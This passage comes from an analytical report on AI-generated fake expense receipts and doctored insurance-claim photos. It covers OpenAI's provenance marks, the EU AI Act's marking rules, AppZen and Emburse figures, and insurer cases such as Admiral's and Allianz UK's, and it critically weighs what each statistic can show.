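standard deviations. In a picture of a million pixels, with a change of one brightness level out of 255 and σ = 20, z is 50, which is far beyond coincidence. If only a quarter of the picture remains, and the detector can still line up the pattern, z is 25. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the real margin is smaller, and SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of this sum. The principle of spreading a weak signal over very many pixels is similar, and it explains why a pixel watermark can survive a screenshot when metadata doesn't.

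Infostart writes that detectors can still recognise a watermarked image after someone has cropped, resized, compressed or screenshotted it, but OpenAI warns that extensive changes can make the watermark undetectable. OpenAI's account is probably more reliable, because the company would benefit from claiming that the watermark was more durable.

SynthID also carries less information than a signed record. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample result for an image that has a C2PA record with a trusted signature, OpenAI as the issuer, and a creation time of 18:34 on 27 July 2026. The SynthID result for that image is "not detected". OpenAI uses both marks because one can be present without the other.

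ChatGPT images from before 19 May 2026 generally had only the metadata mark, so a screenshot of one from 2025 would have lost the only mark OpenAI had announced by then. Any count of AI receipts from that period that relies on OpenAI's marks will miss some, and possibly most.

### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

OpenAI runs a public page that checks uploaded images, audio files and PDFs for the company's marks. On 31 July 2026 it opened the same check to other companies' software. A positive result is strong evidence that one of OpenAI's tools processed the image, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. An employee who photographs a genuine receipt and asks ChatGPT to brighten it may well get back a marked image. The sensible response to a marked receipt is to ask for the original or the bank's record of the payment.

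A mark on a photograph of car damage doesn't show whether the policyholder had ChatGPT remove glare or add the dent. OpenAI states that the result of a check for the mark also doesn't identify who made the content, or why.

OpenAI draws no conclusion when its check finds no mark, and the arithmetic supports that. If 20 of 1,000 receipts came from image models and half of those 20 still have a readable mark, the check finds 10 and misses 10. The chance that an unmarked receipt is AI-generated is then about 1% (10 of 990), down from 2% before the check. If the mark survives on only one fake in ten, the chance is 1.8%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often marks survive, and OpenAI's help page doesn't give that rate for images. It does give detection rates for its text watermark, which range from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish at a false-positive rate of 1%, before any strengthening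 of the signal.

Even perfect marks would identify only some fakes. OpenAI's tool checks only for OpenAI's marks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that the measures don't affect images from other companies' tools. An insurer would have to run a separate check for each maker that offers one. Template receipts and shallowfakes never had an AI mark. So a missing mark doesn't show that a receipt is genuine, and a claims team that took it as reassurance would be worse off than one that didn't check.

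Checks with the tool are free up to a limit. Organisations such as newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for a higher limit, but OpenAI excludes "commercial fraud prevention" from that programme, even though companies trying to catch fraud have the most obvious use for the tool. An expense platform can still use the ordinary allowance, but may not be able to check every receipt if it handles a very large number. The exclusion fits poorly with OpenAI's position in 2025, when it offered the metadata as part of its answer to people worried about fraud.

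### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that machines can recognise it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 50 as a whole.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added a paragraph to Article 111 of the Act that gave providers of existing systems more time to comply with Article 50(2). Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026. Systems that came to market on or after 2 August had to comply from the start. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, confirms that the extra time has now run out.

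OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, early enough to benefit. Images 2.5 came out on 8 September, and whether it counted as a new system or an update to ChatGPT is a legal question. The distinction made little practical difference, because OpenAI had been using both marks since May.

The Act doesn't prescribe a method for marking images. The European Commission (2026) accepts that metadata and watermarks can be appropriate for Article 50(2), even though people can't see them. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show that their own approach meets the requirement. OpenAI has signed the code. Infostart puts the maximum fine for breaching the requirement at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act's highest penalties, €35 million or 7%, apply to prohibited practices, although Interia's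 *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* leads with them.

Basic photo editing is exempt from the marking requirement. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, noise reduction and minor colour adjustments are exempt, but removing an object requires a mark. By that logic, providers must also mark an image if their model adds a crack to a bumper or rewrites the total on a receipt. Interia adds that providers don't have to mark material from before 2 August 2026, so the requirement doesn't cover pictures that people generated in 2025 and saved.

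Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has prohibited providers from offering systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards are in place to prevent it. The amendment lists training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard, and William Fry infers that a provider relying only on contractual terms would struggle to show it had done enough. For forged receipts and invented dents, the AI Act requires providers to mark the images but not to refuse to make them.

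## Expense claims: what the platforms counted from autumn 2025 to summer 2026

On 26 October 2025, the Financial Times published two figures that many later articles repeated. AppZen, whose software audits expense reports for large employers, said AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none in 2024. That is a share of fraudulent documents, so it doesn't show how many expense claims are fake. Ramp, which sells company cards and payment software, said its new software had caught more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days, but this total doesn't cover expense claims. PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* presented both figures as signs that AI was helping employees cheat their employers.

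### What the 14% was a share of

AppZen found that AI fakes made up 14% of the documents it had already judged fraudulent. Müller (2025), in *AI fraud*, wrote that they made up about 14% of all the receipts AppZen reviewed. If one receipt in 1,000 were fraudulent, AppZen's figure would mean 14 AI fakes in every 100,000 receipts, while Müller's would mean 14,000.

Two other platforms gave a better idea of the overall rate that September, in a New York Times article that The Star republished as *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025). Expensify said it detected hundreds of AI-generated receipts a month among the millions it processed, which works out to less than 0.1%. SAP Concur, a larger expense platform, said its auditing tool had flagged about 1% of the receipts it audited as potentially AI-generated.

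SAP Concur's rate is at least ten times Expensify's, but it includes receipts that are only "potentially" fake, which may explain much of the gap. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine receipts would produce SAP Concur's figure even if nobody had submitted a fake. Expensify's count, by contrast, leaves out every fake that the software missed.

The New York Times article also gave a different figure from AppZen, which said in early September that chatbots had produced about 30% of the fraudulent receipts it was catching. Image editors and template services had produced the rest. The Financial Times figure for that month was less than half as high. AppZen may have used a wider denominator for the Financial Times figure, since "documents" can include invoices and other paperwork, but neither report explains the difference.

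The discrepancy also affects whether older kinds of fake receipts appear to have declined or grown. AppZen said the number of fraudulent receipts it caught had risen by about 30% since May 2024, so for every 100 it caught then, it was catching 130 by September 2025. If 30% of the 130 were AI-generated, there were 39 AI fakes and 91 older ones, and AI had begun to replace templates and editing. If only 14% were, there were 18 AI fakes and 112 older ones, and the older methods were growing too. AppZen may also have gained customers or improved its software over those 16 months, either of which could raise the total without any increase in fraud.

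### Ramp's million dollars

Ramp (2025) had announced its figure on 7 October, in a press release for software that processes bills from suppliers. The software compares each invoice with the supplier's history and payment details, and warns the customer about suspicious ones before payment. According to a footnote, the $1 million is the total value of the bills that the software flagged as fraudulent and early customers then deleted.

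These were suppliers' bills, not staff receipts, and Ramp didn't say that AI had produced them. Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Ramp Launches Fraud Fighting, Bill Payment AI Agents* (2025) describes the crime Ramp was targeting, in which an outsider, rather than an employee, sends a business a false invoice that appears to come from a legitimate supplier.

Ramp's count has one advantage over AppZen's: a customer looked at each flagged bill and chose to delete it. Customers may have deleted some of the bills because they were duplicates or mistakes, but either way they didn't pay the $1 million.

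Much of the press coverage left out these distinctions. TechRadar's *Workers are scamming their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts* said Ramp's figure "seconded" AppZen's. IBTimes UK's headline, *AI Tools Fuel Rise in Fake Business Receipts as Companies Lose Millions*, presented the issue as one of large losses, and ICAEW (2025) wrote that AI-generated expenses were "costing firms millions". Ramp's million was the only sum of money among the Financial Times figures that most outlets repeated.

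The Financial Times also reported a survey by Medius, another seller of expense software. About 30% of the American and British finance professionals surveyed said they had noticed more falsified receipts since GPT-4o launched in 2024. The figure reflects their impressions rather than a count of receipts, and the period it covers begins more than ten months before GPT-4o's image generator came out.

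### AppZen's count to May 2026

In June 2026 the trade publication Accounting Today reported a longer series from AppZen, which PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) summarised. In that series, AI-generated receipts rose from 0% of flagged fraudulent documents in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. AppZen found 1,471 of these receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed a total of $148,143. Business2Community, a business news site, adds that AI fakes first outnumbered template fakes in April 2026.

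The PYMNTS headline overstates the finding, because AppZen's 70.8% covers only flagged documents and leaves out expense fraud committed with genuine receipts.

The total works out to about $101 a receipt, $199 an employee and $851 a company. Each employee submitted about two AI fakes on average. By comparison, the median loss in ACFE's expense cases, which tend to be serious, was $36,000.

TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* and Business2Community both take AppZen's total to cover the full 14 months, which works out at about 105 AI fakes a month. PYMNTS's wording could also mean a shorter period. If employees had claimed the $148,143 in a single month, the yearly total would be about $1.8 million, or some $10,000 for each of the 174 companies. The 14-month reading is more likely, and on that reading AppZen's data doesn't support a headline that suggests a typical company is losing millions.

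Losses of millions across all employers are quite possible, though. At $851 each, about 1,175 companies would reach $1 million, and there are far more employers than that. AppZen's total also excludes the fakes it missed. But the 174 companies are only those where it found at least one AI fake, so the average across all its customers would be lower. The Swedish business site Dagens PS also pointed out, as most coverage did not, that the $148,143 is what employees tried to claim, not an established loss.

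### Small receipts and a few large claimants

According to Business2Community, the median AI-generated fake receipt was for $32, less than a third of the mean. Half of the 1,471 receipts were therefore for $32 or less, and that half totalled at most about $23,600, or 16% of the money claimed.

Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* describes one employee who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, which adds up to less than $2,250. The largest total for one person was $12,900. That person is probably among the 745 and, if so, accounts for almost 9% of all the money claimed. AppZen put the rate of repeat offenders at 41% at an unnamed company among the ten largest in the US by revenue.

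Kunal Verma, AppZen's co-founder and chief technology officer, called this a "high-volume, low-dollar attack pattern" and said that employees deliberately kept the claims below the limits for automatic approval. The amounts don't prove that, because most lunches and taxi rides are cheap, and an employee faking an ordinary expense will usually produce a small receipt without thinking about limits. Two receipts per employee isn't a high volume either, although the person with 45 fits Verma's description well.

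The mean amount claimed was $182 for template fakes and about $101 for AI fakes. AI may have made forgery easy enough to be worth doing for small sums. AppZen's software may also be better at finding small AI fakes than large ones, or the two groups of employees may have been claiming for different things. AppZen's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

AppZen also ranked countries by the number and total value of fake invoice lines. India ranked first by number and the US by value. Australia came second by value but wasn't in the top five by number, so its fake lines were for large amounts on average. The rankings don't show where employees cheat most, because a country with many AppZen users will rank high even if its staff are unusually honest.

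The New York Times article describes a batch of AI-generated receipts that AppZen found for flights and hotels in Bangkok. The employee who submitted them had not been there. Anant Kale, AppZen's chief executive, said that people more commonly start with a fake receipt for a real expense, perhaps because they have lost the original, and do it again when nobody notices. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* also says that some fakes replace lost receipts. The $148,143 may therefore include meals that employees really bought.

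### What a share of flagged documents can show

A rise from 0% to 70.8% could have several causes. Let A be the number of AI fakes that employees submit and T the number of older fakes, and let a and t be the software's recall for each. If the software flags no genuine receipts, then

AI share of flagged fakes = aA / (aA + tT)

Suppose the software catches every fake, and employees used to submit 100 template fakes a month. If they switch to AI for 71 of them, the AI share rises to 71% and the number of fakes stays the same. If they keep submitting all 100 and add 245 made with AI, the AI share is also 71%, but the number of fakes has more than tripled.

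The AI share of flagged fakes can rise even when employees don't change their behaviour. Say they submit 300 AI fakes and 100 of the older kind every month, and the software always catches 90 of the older ones. If it also catches 10% of the AI fakes, it flags 30, and the AI share is 25%. If an update raises that 10% to 75%, it flags 225, and the AI share rises to 71%.

AppZen's software changed during the period. Kale told The New York Times that the company started building a tool to detect receipts made with chatbots after it saw people discussing them online. The 0% figure for March 2025 is believable because ChatGPT's new image model was available for only the last week of the month, but a detector built for older fakes would also have missed some of the first AI-generated ones. Some of the later increase must be due to the new tool, but AppZen hasn't said how much.

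The 1,471 receipts that AppZen calls fake may also include genuine ones flagged by mistake. The coverage doesn't give the number that employers confirmed as fake by asking the employee or the restaurant. The headlines also left out Verma's comment to Treasury News Network that fake receipts were still an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts submitted.

The series is still good evidence that employees went from demonstrating AI-generated receipts to submitting them in real claims, since AppZen was finding suspected cases at 174 companies about a year after the first fakes appeared on X. It is also decent evidence that AI had become a common way to fake a receipt, because the change seems too large for better detection alone to explain. It can't show how common fake receipts are or whether total fraud has increased.

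AppZen has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, and its marketing is less careful than Verma is. One of its webinar pages says that people created more than 3.5 million fake receipts on four websites in six months, and the presenter multiplies this by £10 per receipt to suggest an enormous loss. The page gives no source for the number, which counts receipts created, not receipts submitted to an employer. The total also comes from the older kind of website, but the page uses it to advertise protection against AI.

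### Emburse's survey

On 23 June 2026, the day Accounting Today reported AppZen's figures, the expense platform Emburse published a survey on the use of AI to fake receipts. Atomik Research had questioned 1,000 professionally employed adults in the US and 1,000 in the UK online between 5 and 8 May. In the US, 40% said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense, compared with 29% in the UK.

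Emburse broke down the US figure by purpose: 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had raised the value of a real one, and 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. These are shares of all US respondents, because they add up to the 40% who admitted making a fake. PYMNTS and Business2Community mistakenly reported them as shares of the employees who had made a fake.

The mistake understates the result. On PYMNTS's reading, 7.6% of US respondents had invented a purchase with AI (19% of 40%). Emburse claims that 19% of all US respondents had, which is nearly half of those who admitted making a fake.

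The 40% figure also combines different kinds of behaviour. Someone who recreates a lost receipt for a taxi they really took has made a false document, but the employer owes them the money. Without that group, the US figure is 34%. Emburse's US release doesn't print the question, so it is hard to know what respondents counted as a fake receipt.

The British release, Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* (2026), used a broader description, reporting that 29% of respondents had used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts. Respondents in both countries probably answered the same question, because TechFinitive gives a combined figure of 34%, close to the average of 40% and 29%, and describes it only as generating a fake receipt.

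Emburse gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. For a random sample of 1,000 people, of whom 40% say yes, the standard formula gives

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030

This covers only chance variation in a random sample. It doesn't cover errors from respondents who misunderstand the question or click through an online survey without reading it, or from a panel whose members differ from other workers.

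Some of the answers suggest that this was a real problem. Emburse says that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts. It is hard to believe that so many professionals went to that trouble when ChatGPT would make a fake receipt on request. Only 27% of the US respondents admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances. Fewer people admitted to this than to making a receipt with AI, even though it is an older form of cheating and easier, since the receipt is real.

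The survey is also hard to reconcile with the platforms' findings. If the 174 companies in AppZen's count averaged 5,000 employees (an invented figure, but a modest one for large companies), they would employ 870,000 people. If 40% of those employees had made an AI receipt, that would be 348,000 people, whereas AppZen found 745. Many employees never file expenses, and some respondents may have made a receipt without submitting it, but those explanations would have to account for a more than 400-fold difference.

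People often hide their own dishonesty in surveys, which would make 40% an underestimate, and AppZen's software surely misses many fakes. These are reasonable grounds for not dismissing the survey result. Still, the survey supports the claim that making an AI receipt is no longer rare more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

Emburse also reported that 40% of the US respondents who had made fakes used AI tools their employer paid for, which would be 16% of all US respondents. That finding got a lot of attention because it suggests employers are paying for tools used to defraud them. It also fits Emburse's sales pitch. In the release, chief revenue officer Michele Shepard says the "only effective defense" is AI-powered prevention and detection, which Emburse sells.

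### Individual cases

The best-documented recent case involved ordinary editing software. Dagens PS reports that a former commander in the Norwegian army confessed to aggravated fraud and forgery over expenses from a family trip to Orlando. According to the indictment, he used Adobe software to remove his relatives' names from flight tickets and accommodation documents, and changed the listed number of people staying in a rented flat, to make it look as if he had travelled alone on duty. He also submitted receipts for $250 of food or drink that nobody had consumed.

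He received 82,393 Norwegian kroner, or about $8,800 at the exchange rates Dagens PS uses. That is about as much as 87 AI fakes of the average size in AppZen's count. An employee came across the receipts by chance, without the help of detection software. The armed forces reported him to the police on 26 January 2026, and he retired in March. A district court was due to hear the case at the end of September. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, although a confession normally reduces it.

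Dagens PS presented the case and AppZen's figures as part of a growing problem, but an image model would have helped him only a little, because he had real tickets and only needed to delete names from them. Office software has been able to do that for years.

Courts already have a way to handle forged receipts. Mondaq's *Industrial Court Upholds Dismissals For Falsified Travel Claims* describes two Malaysian technicians who lost their jobs over hotel receipts from September 2022, before image models could write convincing text. Their employers visited the address on one receipt and found a different hotel there. Another hotel confirmed it hadn't issued the receipts in its name, and the employers noted that it wrote its receipts by hand, but the technicians had submitted printed ones. Once the employers had shown clear evidence of forgery, the court expected the technicians to prove the receipts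 were genuine, and they couldn't.

That reasoning does not depend on how the technicians made the receipts, so it should apply equally to AI fakes. Misty Marris, a US trial lawyer, said in Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* that submitting fake receipts for invented expenses would be a valid reason for dismissal and could also be a crime. She added that using an AI platform might lead to federal charges such as wire fraud.

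As of December 2026, there doesn't appear to be a well-known ruling, at least in English, about a receipt an employee made with AI. One reason may be the small amounts involved, since few employers would go to court over the $199 in AppZen's figures. Employers may also dismiss people quietly or let them repay the money. The New York Times article doesn't say what happened to the employee with the Bangkok receipts.

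AppZen's count to mid-May also appears to be the most recent from any expense platform. A later survey, Medius' *87% of Finance Professionals Have Ignored Fraudulent Expenses, Reimbursements, or Claims* (2026), published in August, suggests that many small fakes never become a case. Of the 2,386 finance executives it surveyed in four countries, 87% said they had ignored a small claim that they believed was fraudulent. Medius calls such minor cheating "shallowfakes", a word insurers use for edited photographs. Medius also sells software to finance departments, and executives who had ignored only one such claim in their entire career would still count towards the 87%. But if even a fraction of them routinely let a doubtful $32 lunch pass, dismissals and court cases will show very little of what employees submit.

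## Insurance claims: the cases and counts of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have described AI fakes in more detail than expense platforms, but have published fewer counts of them. Some explained how they spotted a false claim, and Admiral gave the BBC several of the pictures. The large totals insurers announced, such as Admiral's £86.8 million for 2025, cover all kinds of fraud. None of the big British insurers appears to have published anything like AppZen's series on the AI share of flagged documents.

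### False damage and false number plates

The simplest fake adds damage to a photograph of an undamaged vehicle. In a press release of 5 June, Allianz UK (2026) gave the example of a photograph showing a van with a cracked front bumper, and said "AI photo editing" had added the crack.

The tradesman's van in Rosanes's *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* is almost certainly the one from the LV= shallowfake case of spring 2024. The details match, including the original picture on social media and the false invoice for about £1,000. Allianz may have since learned more about how the fraudsters made the crack, or only the label may have changed. Either way, the claim predates GPT-4o's image generator, though it looks recent because the article retells it beside Allianz's fraud total for 2025.

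Allianz UK also described a fraudster who found a Mercedes for sale online. He staged an accident with a similar Mercedes and used AI to give it the advertised car's number plate. Investigators noticed that the damaged car was a different model. The company gave no date or amount. Zurich had already described a very similar number-plate fraud.

Admiral's best-known example is a damaged grey Land Rover. Thomas reported in *Fake damage and imaginary watches* (BBC Wales) that one picture of the car had an AI-generated number plate, while a similar picture with a different plate supported a duplicate claim. The damage may well have been real, so a handler looking only for fake dents could have passed both. Comparing the two claims would show the same dents on supposedly different cars. Admiral rejected the false claims but has not published the amount or explained how its staff connected them.

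Financial Express wrote that fraudsters had reused the Land Rover picture across "multiple claims". Admiral's press release *The White Lie Effect* (7 April 2026) lists the case among its examples but says only that someone altered the plate "to claim twice".

Exaggerated damage is harder for insurers to deal with than invented damage, because the accident happened and they may owe the customer something. Thomas showed the back of a dark car on which, according to the BBC, a customer had used AI to exaggerate the damage. Admiral lists damage to the rear of a vehicle "added in photoshop". If these are the same car, the two accounts differ on whether there was any real damage. Both could still be right about the tool, since Photoshop includes inpainting. John Davies of the Insurance Fraud Bureau, an industry body, told the BBC that opportunistic customers were using AI to exaggerate genuine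 claims, while organised gangs used it to produce fake documents more efficiently.

### Invented watches and a flooded kitchen

Other customers claimed for possessions that never existed. One sent Admiral a close-up of a gold and diamond watch on a wrist, which Thomas described as clearly AI-generated. Admiral rejected the claim but again gave no value. In a separate example, Admiral said a customer had used an "AI filter" to make a designer watch look damaged.

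That AI filter is the only explicit mention of AI in Admiral's list of five "AI-doctored or digitally altered" claims. Two others involved photoshopped images of the car and a pair of designer shoes. Based on the BBC's account, the Land Rover claim probably also involved AI. In the fifth, a customer submitted pictures of damaged luggage taken from the internet, which requires no alteration. Admiral also called many of the manipulated images it receives "amateurish".

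The largest documented claim was for £80,000. A customer told Allianz UK that a leaking pipe had flooded an entire kitchen floor, and sent a photograph. Staff assessing the claim found that the repair invoices were fake and that the property had already needed major renovation. They then analysed the photograph further and found ripples that looked inconsistent and reflections that didn't match the kitchen cabinets. Investigators concluded that the kitchen had never flooded.

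According to Allianz UK, the paperwork and the condition of the property raised suspicion before the water did. Allianz UK attributed the picture to AI but didn't say how the customer had made the invoices, and the same is true of the invoice in the van case.

Insurers can describe only the fakes they caught, which are probably cruder than the ones they paid out on. Raimondas Bieliauskas, head of vehicle claims at the insurer ERGO in Lithuania, said in July 2026 that generated or altered damage photographs almost always contain errors, according to ELTA's *Nuo DI sugeneruotų nuotraukų iki spąstų žiedinėse sankryžose*. His experts assess hundreds of real damaged cars and know what a broken headlight looks like, so his view is useful to set against those of more alarmed colleagues. But he would have counted any error-free fake that got past his staff as a genuine claim.

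### The accused rental host

One of the most widely reported cases of 2025 was a dispute over a New York flat, though it didn't involve an insurer. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, had to decide largely from a host's photographs whether a guest owed the host for damage. An insurer has much the same task when it handles a home claim without a visit.

The Guardian first reported the case on 2 August 2025 in *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim*. A London-based academic had booked a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan for two and a half months but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then claimed she had caused more than £12,000 ($16,000) of damage. According to VICE's *Airbnb host accused of using AI to fake 16k in damage*, the claim included a cracked coffee table, a ruined mattress, a damaged sofa, a robot vacuum cleaner and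 a microwave.

An Airbnb guest denied all of a host's damage claims against her, according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025). She said she had left the flat in good condition and had only two visitors during her stay. She compared the host's pictures and found what she called "visual discrepancies in images of the same object", which she argued could not occur in unedited photographs.

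Her reasoning is sound in principle. Allowing for perspective, a real crack keeps its shape when the table is photographed from another angle. If an image model adds a crack to each photograph separately, the two cracks may not match. But differences in lighting or lens can mislead an untrained eye, as can further damage to the table between photographs.

Airbnb apologised, refunded her almost £4,300 and began an internal review of how it had handled the case. The Guardian called the host's damage claim false, but reported the image manipulation as the guest's allegation. Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos* dropped the "allegedly" in its opening sentence, which said the host had used AI to doctor the pictures. The refund shows that Airbnb no longer relied on the host's account, but doesn't establish whether he used a tool to alter the images,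 or which one.

### Admiral, Aviva and Allianz UK

Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million in 2024. It attributed the rise to customers exaggerating their claims and to its own improved detection. It said AI-manipulated images and documents also contributed, but did not estimate how much. The BBC reported that Admiral had recorded a 71% rise "in fraud" and partly blamed AI, but did not mention the improved detection.

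The rise was £35.9 million. If AI fakes accounted for all of it and none of the other fraud, they would make up 41% of the 2025 total. Admiral names two other causes, so the real share is probably well below that. The published figures are equally consistent with a share of 2% and one of 20%.

The industry figures also suggest that something particular to Admiral contributed to its increase. British insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 14% from £1.18 billion, according to Association of British Insurers figures in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. If Admiral counts fraud in the same way as the association, it accounted for more than a fifth of the industry's increase. Every insurer's customers had access to the same image models, so the arrival of these models can't easily explain why Admiral's total grew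 five times as fast as the industry's. Possible explanations include better detection, growth in Admiral's business or a change in what it counts.

Aviva (2026) reported more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its brands in 2025. It called this a record, but the total can't be compared with Aviva's earlier ones because it includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, following Aviva's purchase of Direct Line that July. The total also covers "suspect" claims, a looser category than proven fraud.

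Aviva said that claims supported by AI-generated images and manipulated documents were increasing, particularly in motor insurance, but did not give a number or share. Its comparisons with 2024 exclude Direct Line, which makes them more useful. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, which Aviva attributed to more high-value attempts to inflate claims, including those for injury, credit hire (the cost of a replacement car), vehicle damage and repairs. Doctored photographs and false invoices can support inflated claims for damage and repairs, but they are of little use in an injury claim.

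Allianz UK reported in 2026 that it had stopped nearly £174 million of fraud in 2025, compared with £157 million in 2024. Insurance Age's *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record* gives the rise as 10.5%. The company counted more than 34,200 cases, which Rosanes printed as 32,400, apparently by swapping two digits. Allianz UK said that AI image altering was "on the rise" but did not say how much of the total involved it. The figures include nothing comparable to the 300% rise in edited media that the company had reported earlier.

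Much of Allianz UK's total does not involve photographs. Insurance Business' *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* reported a 61% increase in contrived accidents, in which a fraudster causes a real collision with an unsuspecting driver, and about £15 million of policy fraud by ghost brokers, who sell bogus or invalid insurance. Aviva said fraudsters were moving away from staged collisions, but its experience may not be typical, because the industry-wide category that covers contrived incidents and losses grew by about 30%, to around 5,600 cases. That category would more likely have shrunk if AI were quickly making physical collisions unnecessary.

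The average value of Allianz UK's cases fell during the year. Insurance Age reports 15,800 cases worth £92.6 million for the first six months, or about £5,900 each. That leaves roughly 18,400 cases worth £81 million for the second half, or about £4,400 each. Either a large number of small AI fakes or a batch of cheap bogus policies could have lowered the average.

Sedgwick, which handles claims for insurers, reported £41 million of savings from fraud detection in 2025, up 11%, and told Insurance Times that it was seeing more claims with AI-generated images or convincing fake documents. Ecclesiastical, a specialist insurer, investigated 20% more suspected cases than in 2024 but uncovered £3 million of fraud, down from more than £4 million, according to Insurance Age's *Ecclesiastical uncovers £3m of fraudulent claims, down on 2024*. With about 280 cases, a few large claims can determine whether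 the total rises or falls.

### Lithuania

The Lithuanian insurer Lietuvos draudimas published a more recent total on 18 November 2026. In a press release, which the news agency ELTA carried as *Draudikai*, it said customers and others had dishonestly tried to obtain about €8 million from it so far that year, compared with €7.6 million in all of 2025. If the figure runs to the date of publication and the pace holds, the total for 2026 will be about €9.1 million, 19% more than in 2025.

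The €8 million in the insurer's release on AI fakes covers attempts "by various means", including AI, and the insurer gave no separate figure for AI fakes. Edgaras Tomas Paberalis, who heads its legal representation group, said only that staff were recording such cases more and more often. Some customers exaggerated real damage, while others claimed for events that never happened. He added that when the company catches a customer, it checks their earlier claims and sometimes finds that they have done it before.

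Older methods of fraud account for part of the money. Trakų žemė's *Ekspertai atskleidė* reported that in 2025 the insurer found nearly 3,000 fictitious or misrepresented vehicle claims worth more than €5 million, about two thirds of that year's total. Some came from drivers who wait for another car to change lanes and then accelerate into its path, so the damage they photograph is real.

### Figures that claim to count AI fakes

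TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reported in November 2026 that criminals had used generative AI to fabricate evidence in one in five fake claims made to Zurich UK. Zurich had found 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million in 12 months, so a fifth would be about 870 claims. If the one-in-five figure is right, it would be the most useful number any British insurer has released.

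The article doesn't explain how anyone identified the AI evidence, or whether "one in five" refers to all 4,359 claims or to a smaller group that Zurich analysed with the software company Quantexa. According to the article, Zurich also used advanced analytics and AI to identify £17.9 million of the fraud, or 16% of the total. Because that share is close to a fifth, Zurich's use of AI may have been confused with the fraudsters' somewhere between Zurich's analysis and the article. Until Zurich publishes a method, the one-in-five figure is worth following up but shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

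FraudFlow, a Turkish company that sells fraud detection to insurers, has published a much smaller but more direct count. Its founder, Güneş İnal, said its software had found 39 suspect claim files, worth about 6.5 million lira in total, that contained AI-manipulated images. Habertürk's *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı* reported the figure in October 2026 and said fraudsters particularly liked to fake broken glass, because insurers pay small claims quickly from photographs.

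The 39 files averaged about 167,000 lira. İnal didn't say how many files the software had checked or how many of the 39 were confirmed by insurers as fraud. Without the number checked, the rate of suspect files is unknown. Unlike the much larger British totals, though, the figure specifically counts suspect files with altered images.

The largest figure is an estimate by Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* reports Gen Re's estimate that "AI-enhanced" insurance fraud cases in the US more than quadrupled, from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. The article doesn't define "AI-enhanced" or explain how the cases were estimated.

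The 2022 figure is hard to interpret. Image models could not yet produce a convincing invoice, and Photoshop would not have inpainting for another year. If the true number was anywhere near 20,000, "AI-enhanced" must cover much more than generated photographs and receipts. Gen Re's wider work on fraud also suggests a broader meaning. *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud* (Araullo, 2026) describes an analysis that Gen Re developed with the National Insurance Crime Bureau, a US industry body. The analysis deals largely with injury claims and also mentions fabricated police reports and medical records, fake identities and cloned voices.

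Even 80,000 cases would be a small part of American insurance fraud. If they averaged $10,000 each, they would total $800 million, less than 2% of the roughly $45 billion a year that the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud attributes to property and casualty fraud alone. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the $10,000 average is invented and the coalition's figure is an estimate.

### What "altered" meant in Verisk's survey

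On 17 March 2026 Verisk (2026) published two surveys, one of 1,000 US consumers and one of 300 insurance claims professionals. Among the consumers, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to consider digitally altering a claim image or document to strengthen their case, even if that broke the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Generation Z, 49% among millennials, 28% among Generation X and 12% among baby boomers.

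"Altering" an image here can mean brightening a dark photograph of a real dent, which may help the claims handler, or adding a dent that never existed, which is fraud. When Verisk asked consumers which edits were acceptable, 52% accepted adjusting the brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 49% accepted cropping out an unrelated background. Only 15% accepted exaggerating the damage, and 13% accepted creating images of damage that never occurred.

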